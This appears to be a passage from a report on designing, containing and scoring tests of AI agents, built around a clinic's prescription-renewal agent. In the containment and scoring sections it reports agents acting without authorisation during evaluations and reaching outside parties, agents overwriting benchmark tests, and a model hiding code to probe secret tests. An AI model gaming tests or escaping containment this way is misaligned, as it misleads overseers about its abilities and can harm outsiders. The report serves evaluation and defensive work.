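Three of the pairs that the table lists as covered are not actually tested. They include the physician's ten-minute reply, but Test 1 gives the agent no reason to contact a physician. The testers have to check the trajectory for a handover to the physician and, if there is none, change the scenario until one occurs.

### Rare and hostile cases

A covering array doesn't account for how often a situation occurs or how much harm it could cause, so testers add scenarios by hand. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a balance of routine and difficult tasks, cases near or beyond the agent's limits, and attempts to get the agent to take prohibited actions. It also lists conflicting instructions, hidden instructions in outside material, failed tools, late handovers, and situations in which the agent should pause safely or recover.

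Cases at the edge of a rule are particularly useful because the tester knows which rule the agent might break. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) records each case on a card with four entries: the workflow, the condition the agent should enforce, the user action that could lead the agent to violate it, and the success criteria. At the clinic, the workflow might be a renewal, and the condition might be a maximum of 90 days. The patient asks for two 90-day renewals at once because she is going abroad. The agent succeeds if it orders no more than one and refers the rest of the request to a physician.

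Test scenarios need to include ordinary unclear requests as well as hostile ones. *AgentAtlas* (2026) audited 15 agent benchmarks and found that each isolates one slice of behaviour, and that benchmarks of attacks through tools leave out everyday vagueness. For example, if a patient who takes five drugs writes "same as last time please", the agent has to find out which of them she means.

A narrow set of scenarios can make an agent look better than it is. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated tasks with more varied sequences of tool calls for a common customer-service benchmark. Gemini-3-flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks in nearly every setting, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. The new tasks were also harder, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from their variety.

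### Simulators, sandboxes and shadow deployment

A simulator imitates the world around the agent, such as traffic or patients. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the software the agent will use, where it can place orders that are never carried out. Most tests of the clinic's agent would need both simulated patients to write to it and a copy of the record system for it to work in. In a shadow deployment, the agent receives copies of real requests, but physicians still make the decisions and none of the agent's orders take effect. This tests the agent on realistic requests, but the testers never learn how a patient would have answered the agent's own questions.

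A simulator provides useful evidence only if it resembles reality in the respects that matter for the claim being tested. Engineers can check many of these respects separately in a driving simulator. They brake a real car on a wet test track, enter the same speed and surface in the simulator, and compare the stopping distances. They rebuild a recorded street scene and compare what the car's perception software detects in the real and artificial images. They then run the complete driving software on the same route in both settings, because each steering decision changes what the cameras record next, and small errors can grow.

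Roboticists call the remaining difference between the simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap. They can measure it by running several versions of a robot's controller both in the simulator and on the physical robot. If the simulated floor is slightly too smooth, every version may succeed more often than it would on the physical robot, while the best one still ranks first. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing a version, but not for estimating how often the robot will fail.

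### Simulated users and real people

A simulated customer is usually a language model with a written role. Researchers can't check it by physical measurement, so they have people and models play the same role with the same agent. Two studies from 2026 did this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or shop customers and a program checks the final state of the database.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shop tasks. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in nearly every group by age and by dialect or country, and each completed four tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers had already sorted the tasks into six levels by the agent's success in five runs with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. They measured how well simulation predicted the human results with an expected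 calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$ with people or with the simulated customer, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. Comparing only the averages would miss most of this error, because the agent succeeded with US participants 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% simulated average set by the choice of tasks. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Chance could explain part of both differences, because there were only three tasks per level and five simulated runs per task.

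The results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The calibration error was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for SAE speakers. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Changing only the model behind the simulated customer raised the success rate across all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

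Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through 165 tasks with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Differences in the conversations may explain the gap. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of those GPT-4o wrote as a customer. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers at once, so the agent didn't have to ask. On an index from 0 to 100 that averages similarity to people in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

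Making simulated users more difficult does not reliably fix this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which simulators trained on real conversations lowered the apparent performance of assistants, exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But all four specially trained simulators in the τ-bench comparison produced success rates below the human one, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complex role. A simulated customer who forgets her request also makes the agent fail more often. On 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made one simulator more human in some respects but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

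The measures used to evaluate user simulators also need checking. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, for example by changing its goal or telling it to favour one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten defects. None detected the favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users that accepted broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten defects, though they had designed them with such failures in mind. Even their best measure only weakly separated individual spoiled conversations from sound ones (0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best on all three criteria: ranking agents correctly, matching users as a group and staying faithful to the individual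 user.

The clinic can't adopt these figures directly, because the τ-bench participants were acting as customers and the gaps Zhou, Sun and colleagues found may not extend to clinical conversations. It could give the same cases to simulated patients and to the trained actors medical students practise with, and count how often each group mentions a side effect before the agent asks. Actors also follow a script, so the clinic should compare both groups with transcripts of real renewals. If a simulated patient reports every symptom in her first message, the test would miss the failure the clinic fears most, in which the agent never asks and the patient never mentions her rash. Once the clinic knows how its simulator errs, it can use simulation for broad comparisons and have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard cases, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend.

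### The harness as part of the tested system

The software around the model, called the harness, can change a result even more than the simulated user does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that the player must work out without instructions. On one day in September 2026, its operator, ARC Prize, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from a standard harness in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

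The two headline scores also differ in the model's reasoning effort, which was set to maximum for the first and "high", a lower setting, for the second. With maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%, so the model scored higher in the second harness with no extra reasoning than in the first with maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

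ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to measure what a model can do with its provider's own features. Comparing scores from one with scores from the other leads to errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Neither harness shows how the agent performs in the one the clinic will use. If the clinic's harness shortens long conversations, it could delete the message in which the patient mentioned her rash. The clinic's test record should therefore name the harness, its version and its settings, and the suite should include conversations long enough to trigger the shortening.

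Developers often leave the harness largely untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined conditions in harness code that branch on a model's output. Existing tests covered every outcome for only 14 of the 98 conditions that control how an agent's work proceeds, and never reached 62 of them. They fully covered 15 of the 30 rules that enforce policy. Testers can cover many of these conditions without running a model by feeding the harness prepared outputs, including malformed ones.

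### Scenarios for several agents

Suppose the pharmacy has its own agent to manage stock. The clinic's agent orders 30 tablets of 20 milligrams, but the pharmacy has only 40-milligram tablets, so its agent proposes 15 of those, to be cut in half. The clinic's agent is not allowed to change treatments and refuses when patients ask it to, but it accepts this proposal because it comes from a trusted pharmacy. Each agent could pass all its own tests, because neither set of tests includes such a request from another agent.

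Al-Refai and colleagues explain that one agent's actions become another's observations, so a minor error can spread between them. They recommend assessing each agent's reliability and the integrity of communication and delegated authority. Mirto and colleagues also treat multi-agent concerns as a separate dimension of validation. The number of channels grows quickly as agents are added. Four agents that can all write to one another have twelve one-way channels.

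The testers need scenarios in which a message arrives twice or not at all, two agents each wait for the other, or one agent presents a guess that the next treats as a fact. They also need to check that limits on an agent's authority hold along the whole chain. If the clinic's agent isn't allowed to prescribe a controlled drug, it shouldn't be able to obtain one by asking an agent that is. Some scenarios can use a scripted stand-in for the second agent, which makes a particular fault easy to repeat. Others need both real agents, because a script can't produce misunderstandings that its author didn't think of.

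### Measuring coverage

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for deciding whether a test suite is large enough, and practitioners rely on judgements specific to each project. A high success rate doesn't show that the tests are sufficient, since an agent can complete every renewal without consulting the interaction database.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes drawing the system as a graph and counting how many of its parts the tests exercise. The parts are the agents a run can reach, the tools each may call, the links to restricted tools, and the delegations from one agent to another. In the paper's benchmarks, 49 agents and 47 tools produce 403 parts. A language model writes a scenario for a part, but the part counts as covered only if the scenario reached it in the recorded run. This rule would have caught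 the unused physician in test 1.

A single number for coverage can mislead. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including the share of tools and of intended language models tested, in a geometric mean:

$$C_{\text{overall}} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{5} C_i \right)^{1/5}$$

The product penalises imbalance and is zero if any one kind of coverage is zero, but the final score can still be high when there is a large gap in testing. If the clinic intends to support five models, has tested the agent with only one, and has full coverage of everything else, the score is $0.2^{1/5} \approx 0.72$. The coverage record in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is more useful because it lists the conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards tested and flags the gaps.

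Testers can also check whether a suite finds faults. *M$^3$-Test* judges a suite by the failures it exposes, partly because earlier work on neural networks found that higher coverage of a network's internal units didn't always improve defect detection. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* plants faults, for example by altering one rule in the agent's policy, and then runs the related tests. The clinic could delete the ban on controlled substances from a copy of its agent. If the copy still passes every test, either the suite doesn't test the ban or another safeguard enforces it, and the trajectories should show which.

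### Containing the test

A sandbox must contain the agent being tested, and several failed to do so in 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation in training or evaluation between July and October. About half reached an outside party, including the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. The author, an executive at a security company, puts the true number of cases above 80 by his own count. In Anthropic's cases, he writes, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

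Containing the test environment helps keep the evidence valid and protects outsiders. If an agent in a supposedly closed test can reach the real internet, testers can't tell which of its results depended on outside information. The clinic's testers could also send a real pharmacy an order for an invented patient. Before each series of runs, they should confirm that the sandbox can't contact the real pharmacy, holds no working passwords for the clinic's systems and contains no real patient's address.

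In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, and a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable risk of one. It recommends that evaluators give agents only the access a task needs, discard infrastructure after one use, restrict network connections to an approved list, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. It also recommends that they expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and that they test the controls before relying on them.

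National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the remaining practices, which cover monitoring, response, recovery and reporting. Evaluators should monitor the model, harness, host machine and network, and keep the logs where the agent cannot access them. After an incident, they should stop the affected runs, preserve the evidence and notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. They should restart only after verifying the strengthened controls, for example by replaying the incident.

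The definition leaves out actions caused by hostile instructions hidden in an agent's input, because the agencies count these actions as instructed. The clinic would still need to contain them, since patients write the messages its agent reads. Strict isolation also makes a test less realistic, because a sandbox that isn't connected to the pharmacy's real system can't reproduce its delays and errors. The testers can copy some of these into a stand-in for that system and look for the rest in a shadow deployment, where the agent sees live data but isn't permitted to send orders.

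## Judging whether a run was acceptable

In a closed test environment, the clinic's agent can complete thousands of runs in a night. The clinic then needs an oracle to decide which runs were acceptable. Any oracle can accept a bad run or reject a good one, and both errors distort the agent's measured success rate.

### Checking the final state

The oracle that takes the least effort compares the state at the end of a run with the state a correct run should leave. In the shop, a program could check that the payment service shows exactly one refund of 40 dollars for the cracked kettle. Someone must specify the correct final state for every test case, and the program needs access to every system the agent might have changed.

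The Agentic Benchmark Checklist that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes three requirements for checks of the state a run leaves behind. The expected result should cover every state a successful run could produce. The check should include parts of the system that the agent should leave unchanged. The state should also be complex enough that a trivial change can't match it. When they applied the whole checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found seven in which a passing result didn't reliably mean the agent had completed the task.

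One of these was τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks, so it scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which solved 35%. The clinic would have the same problem with every request its agent should refuse, because an agent that has crashed also sends no forbidden orders. The clinic's program should look for signs of a proper refusal, such as a message to the patient and a handover to the physician.

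A final-state check can also fail good runs. In OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke because websites changed after the benchmark's release. One leading agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low as a result.

Checks that search an answer's text can accept wrong answers. A program that searches for "allergic to penicillin" will also accept "not allergic to penicillin". If the program searches for the correct dose, an agent can pass by listing every possible dose.

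The agent may even be able to change the oracle. SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which follows the checklist, guards against this by having a separate agent compute each score on data that the tested agent can't reach. Another agent inspects every trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

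The clinic could reuse the shop's program for comparing two states, but it would have to write new expected states for each case. Writing these is harder than for refunds, which usually have one correct amount. A 30-day renewal, a 60-day renewal and a handover might all be acceptable for the same patient, and a physician would have to decide which are.

### Flawed tests in two coding benchmarks

Evaluators usually judge an agent's code by whether it passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of a fault, but never sees the tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

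OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, so Epoch's estimate was too low even if every other problem is sound.

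In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests check fixes for three.

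These flaws can reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number may be higher.

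Some tests in SWE-bench Pro check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests, and others to copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

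Tests like these are written for one piece of code, so the clinic can't reuse them, but it can copy the audit. If every version of its agent fails the same case, two physicians could check whether the expected result is right before anyone tries to improve the agent. They should also review a sample of passed cases, because an audit of failures alone won't find tests that are too lenient.

### Rules over the trajectory

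A check of the final state misses an agent that reaches the right result in an unacceptable way, such as by paying a refund before reading the policy. A rule over the trajectory can catch this. The clinic might require, for every step $t$ and every drug $d$:

$$a_t = \text{order}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, u < t : \; a_u = \text{look up}(d)$$

The agent may order a drug only if it looked up the same drug in the interaction database at an earlier step. A program can check this rule whatever other steps the agent takes.

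This rule is still too weak, because an agent can satisfy it by looking up the drug, getting no answer and ordering it anyway. A better version would require the state after the lookup to contain the database's answer. A rule like "refer doubtful cases" would first need a list of observable signs that a case is doubtful.

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes three tools that help with writing rules. AgentPex extracts rules from an agent's prompt, and its developers found that agents frequently violate their own instructions. ContextCov converts written instructions for coding agents into executable checks. AgentRx derives constraints from policies and tool descriptions, then looks for the first failure that a run can't recover from. All three start from written material, so they are unlikely to supply a rule that everyone at the clinic knows but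 hasn't written down.

A rule's general form often carries over from one domain to another. The shop's rule to read the policy before paying has the same structure as the clinic's rule to consult the database before ordering. To reuse the shop's rule, the clinic would have to substitute its own actions and add medical requirements, such as how recent a lookup must be.

### Learning correct behaviour from a few good runs

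Sharma and colleagues propose a method that needs no written rules. It takes two to ten successful runs, identifies which states are essential to success, and checks whether a new run contains them. The researchers developed it for agents that operate a computer through its screen, so each state is a screenshot.

First, the software turns each successful run into a chain in which the nodes are states and the links are actions. It then merges nodes that represent the same state. It uses fast measures of visual similarity for the clear cases and a language model that can read images for the ambiguous ones. For example, the model is instructed to ignore a changed timestamp but not a different error message. The merged chains form a graph that branches where the runs differ and rejoins where they agree.

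The software then looks for dominators, a concept from compiler design. A state $d$ dominates a state $s$ if every path from the start to $s$ passes through $d$. The essential states are the successful end state and the states that dominate it.

Suppose the clinic supplies three good runs:

1. Request, history, database, order, confirmation
2. Request, history, question to the patient, database, order, confirmation
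3. Request, history, database, physician's reply, order, confirmation

In the merged graph, every path to the confirmation passes through the request, the history, the database and the order. These four states and the confirmation are therefore essential. The question and the physician's reply are optional, because the graph has a path around each of them.

For a new run, the software looks for the essential states in the right order and ignores any others in between. It calculates

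$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{essential states found}}{\text{all essential states}} \times 100\%$$

and normally passes the run only if coverage is 100% and the final state matches. A run with both a question to the patient and a physician's reply passes, although no example contained both. A run that goes straight from the history to the order has only four of the five essential states, or 80%, and fails.

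Sharma and colleagues tested the method on one task in the code editor VS Code, for which they had written an extension. They used three successful runs as examples and 25 others as tests. Of the 25, 11 had succeeded and 14 had failed. Eleven of the failures happened because the researchers had left the extension out to simulate a product bug, and the other three were due to the agent's own mistakes. The method classified all 25 runs correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate. The method was worse at explaining failures, correctly identifying the cause of eight of the 11 simulated bug failures and one of the three caused by agent mistakes.

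The reported 100% detection rate is weak evidence that the method would work as well in other uses, since it comes from one application with one artificial bug. The sample of 14 failures is also small. A method that misses 19% of failures would still catch all 14 about one time in twenty.

The method's design would also cause problems for the clinic. Because the software ignores extra states, a run passes even if it sends the same order twice. The method also can't learn that a step is essential only under certain conditions. The three example patients don't have to mention a new symptom, so the physician's reply counts as optional, and a later run passes even if the agent ignores a patient's rash.

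Small sets of examples can also make an optional step look essential. If 80% of acceptable runs include a question to the patient, the chance that all three examples include one is $0.8^3$, or 51%. With ten examples, the chance falls to 11%. If every example included a question, the software would reject any acceptable run without one.

The method can also miss essential steps when their order varies. Suppose the agent asks its safety questions before consulting the database in one example and after it in another. If the software merges the matching states, the graph gains one path that skips the questions and another that skips the database, although no run took either, so neither step counts as essential. The method therefore works best for tasks with a fairly fixed sequence, and the clinic would still need written rules for prohibitions and exceptions.

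To use the method, the clinic would have to collect its own good runs and redefine what counts as a state. For systems without a screen, Sharma and colleagues suggest using database contents or the responses of other software. The clinic would also need new instructions on which differences matter, because changing one digit can double a dose from 20 to 40 milligrams. It could keep the programs that find dominators and match runs. The clinic could instead train a classifier on labelled runs, but the researchers say this takes thousands of examples. If it used a classifier trained elsewhere, it would need separate evidence that the classifier works on renewals.

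### Language models as judges

Some requirements, such as asking about side effects in words the patient understands, are difficult to express as rules or essential states. A language model can act as a judge, reading the trajectory and grading it against written criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. It notes that a judge may favour longer answers, the first of two answers, or the output of related models. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, judges and experts agreed on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%.

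High agreement can hide a poor judge when most runs are good. Suppose a physician and a model each accept 90 of the same 100 renewals. They both accept 82 and both reject two, so they agree on 84%. But the model has accepted eight of the ten renewals that the physician rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

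$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is only $0.02 / 0.18 \approx 0.11$, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies for which Li and colleagues compared it.

How well a judge agrees with experts also depends on which experts provide the reference. In one study from the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared several judges with clinicians on 50 items. Against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.26 and accepted 17 responses that the clinician considered inappropriate, while Grok had a kappa of 0.55.

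Combining judges doesn't reliably help. In the same study, requiring all four judges to accept a response gave a kappa of 0.56, about the same as Grok alone. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge. Li and colleagues did find groups of judges near the top of their range, but those studies involved different tasks, which may explain the difference.

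Kappa in the psychosis study ranged from 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another. The clinic should therefore check its judge on each criterion separately and pay most attention to harmful renewals that the judge accepts.

Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence, because models can share the same error. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between models. The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their grades were better. Much of the difference also came from one examiner, as the other two agreed about as closely as the models did.

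A judge's record in the shop is weak evidence of its accuracy in the clinic. The clinic could reuse the model and the software that sends it trajectories, but physicians would have to write the criteria, grade a sample of renewals, and compare the judge's grades with their own.

### Expert review

Experts can recognise problems that nobody anticipated, and the other oracles depend on their judgement at some point. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much automated tests can miss. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. They objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and, in some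 cases, a failure to fix the original fault.

To measure the inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know who had written each change, accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' automated test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher on average than their acceptance rates.

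The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human developers usually do, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current agents. Together with OpenAI's audit, the study shows that the same benchmark can reject correct solutions to some problems and accept unusable solutions to others. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different problems and possibly different models.

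Disagreement between experts also limits how well any judge can appear to perform. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of language models matched the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did. However, the second panel scored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300. Before the clinic uses one physician's decisions as the reference for a judge, it should have a second physician grade the same runs independently. If the two often disagree, the criteria probably need revising.

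Expert review is also slow. At five minutes per run, a physician would need 83 hours to review 1,000 runs. The clinic could have programs check every run and a model grade most of them. Physicians would then review a random sample and any runs where the programs and the model disagree.

The clinic could reuse the shop's review forms and its practice of hiding a run's origin from reviewers. It would need different reviewers, though, because shop staff who can recognize a faulty kettle aren't qualified to decide whether a rash makes a renewal unsafe.

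### How a scoring rule can decide the result

Testers who know exactly what an agent did still have to decide how to count it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

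METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The three estimates come from the same evaluation but treat cheating differently. Counting it as failure measures how well the model completes tasks by permitted means, while counting it as success measures whether the model can get a passing result by any means. Excluding attempts that involved cheating isn't neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any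 of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The clinic could face the same choice. Suppose its agent must ask every patient about side effects, but in some runs it copies the answers from last month's record. In a test of 200 runs, 150 succeed, 30 fail, and 20 end in a correct order but with copied answers. The success rate is 75% if the runs with copied answers count as failures, 83% if the clinic leaves them out, and 85% if they count as successes. If the clinic requires 80%, whether the agent passes depends on the scoring rule, so the clinic should choose the rule before it sees the results. For this claim, runs with copied answers should count as failures, because the questions are meant to find side effects that have appeared since last month.

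## How many runs support a claim

Suppose the clinic has fixed its scoring rule and tests two versions of its agent ten times on each of 20 scenarios. Each version succeeds in 180 of the 200 runs, or 90%. Version A always passes 18 scenarios and always fails the other two, while Version B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any run, whatever the scenario. As Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, only A's pattern of failure allows a targeted remedy. The clinic can make A safe by sending the two kinds of case it fails to a physician, but B could fail on any kind of case.

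### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with similar names separate these cases. Programmers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits code generation, where a developer can run the tests on several attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, for work such as customer service, where the first attempt is the one that counts. For version B, with eight independent runs of a scenario:

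$$\text{pass@}8 = 1 - 0.1^8 \approx 99.999999\%, \qquad \text{pass}^8 = 0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

Version A scores 90% on both measures, because repeating a task always gives the same result. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

To estimate the measures, testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

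The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With ten runs per scenario, version B succeeds in all ten about 35% of the time, and the fraction is then 1. It succeeds in exactly nine about 39% of the time, which makes the fraction 9/45, or 0.2. Lower success counts add almost nothing to the average, which comes to 0.43, the correct value. Raising each scenario's observed success rate to the eighth power would give about 0.55 on average, because rates that are too high by chance raise the average more than rates that are too low reduce it.

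In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks in τ-bench, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. These scores are out of date, but the estimator is still used, for example in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^k by the average success rate. With $k = 8$, this ratio is 1 for version A and 0.48 for version B. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and fails the rest would also get 1, so the ratio is informative only alongside the average.

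The value of $k$ should match the number of times a user needs the agent to succeed. A patient who renews a prescription every 30 days depends on about 12 renewals a year, and an agent with a 99% chance of success on each renewal would have about an 89% chance of completing all 12.

### What a clean record shows

For harmful renewals, the clinic hopes to see no failures at all. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

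$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%. At 300 renewals a month, a rate that high would still mean about three harmful renewals. The clinic would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

The clinic would have needed to plan for 473 runs to allow one failure and still support the 1% bound. If its engineers correct the fault, they have a new version of the agent and have to start counting runs from zero again.

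Good agents can also fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 300 meets the clinic's 1% limit but has only a 37% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,300. Evaluators use a power analysis to work out these chances before they choose the number of runs. The bound also holds only if the oracle catches every failure, and only for the mix of cases the clinic tested.

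### The mileage problem in driving

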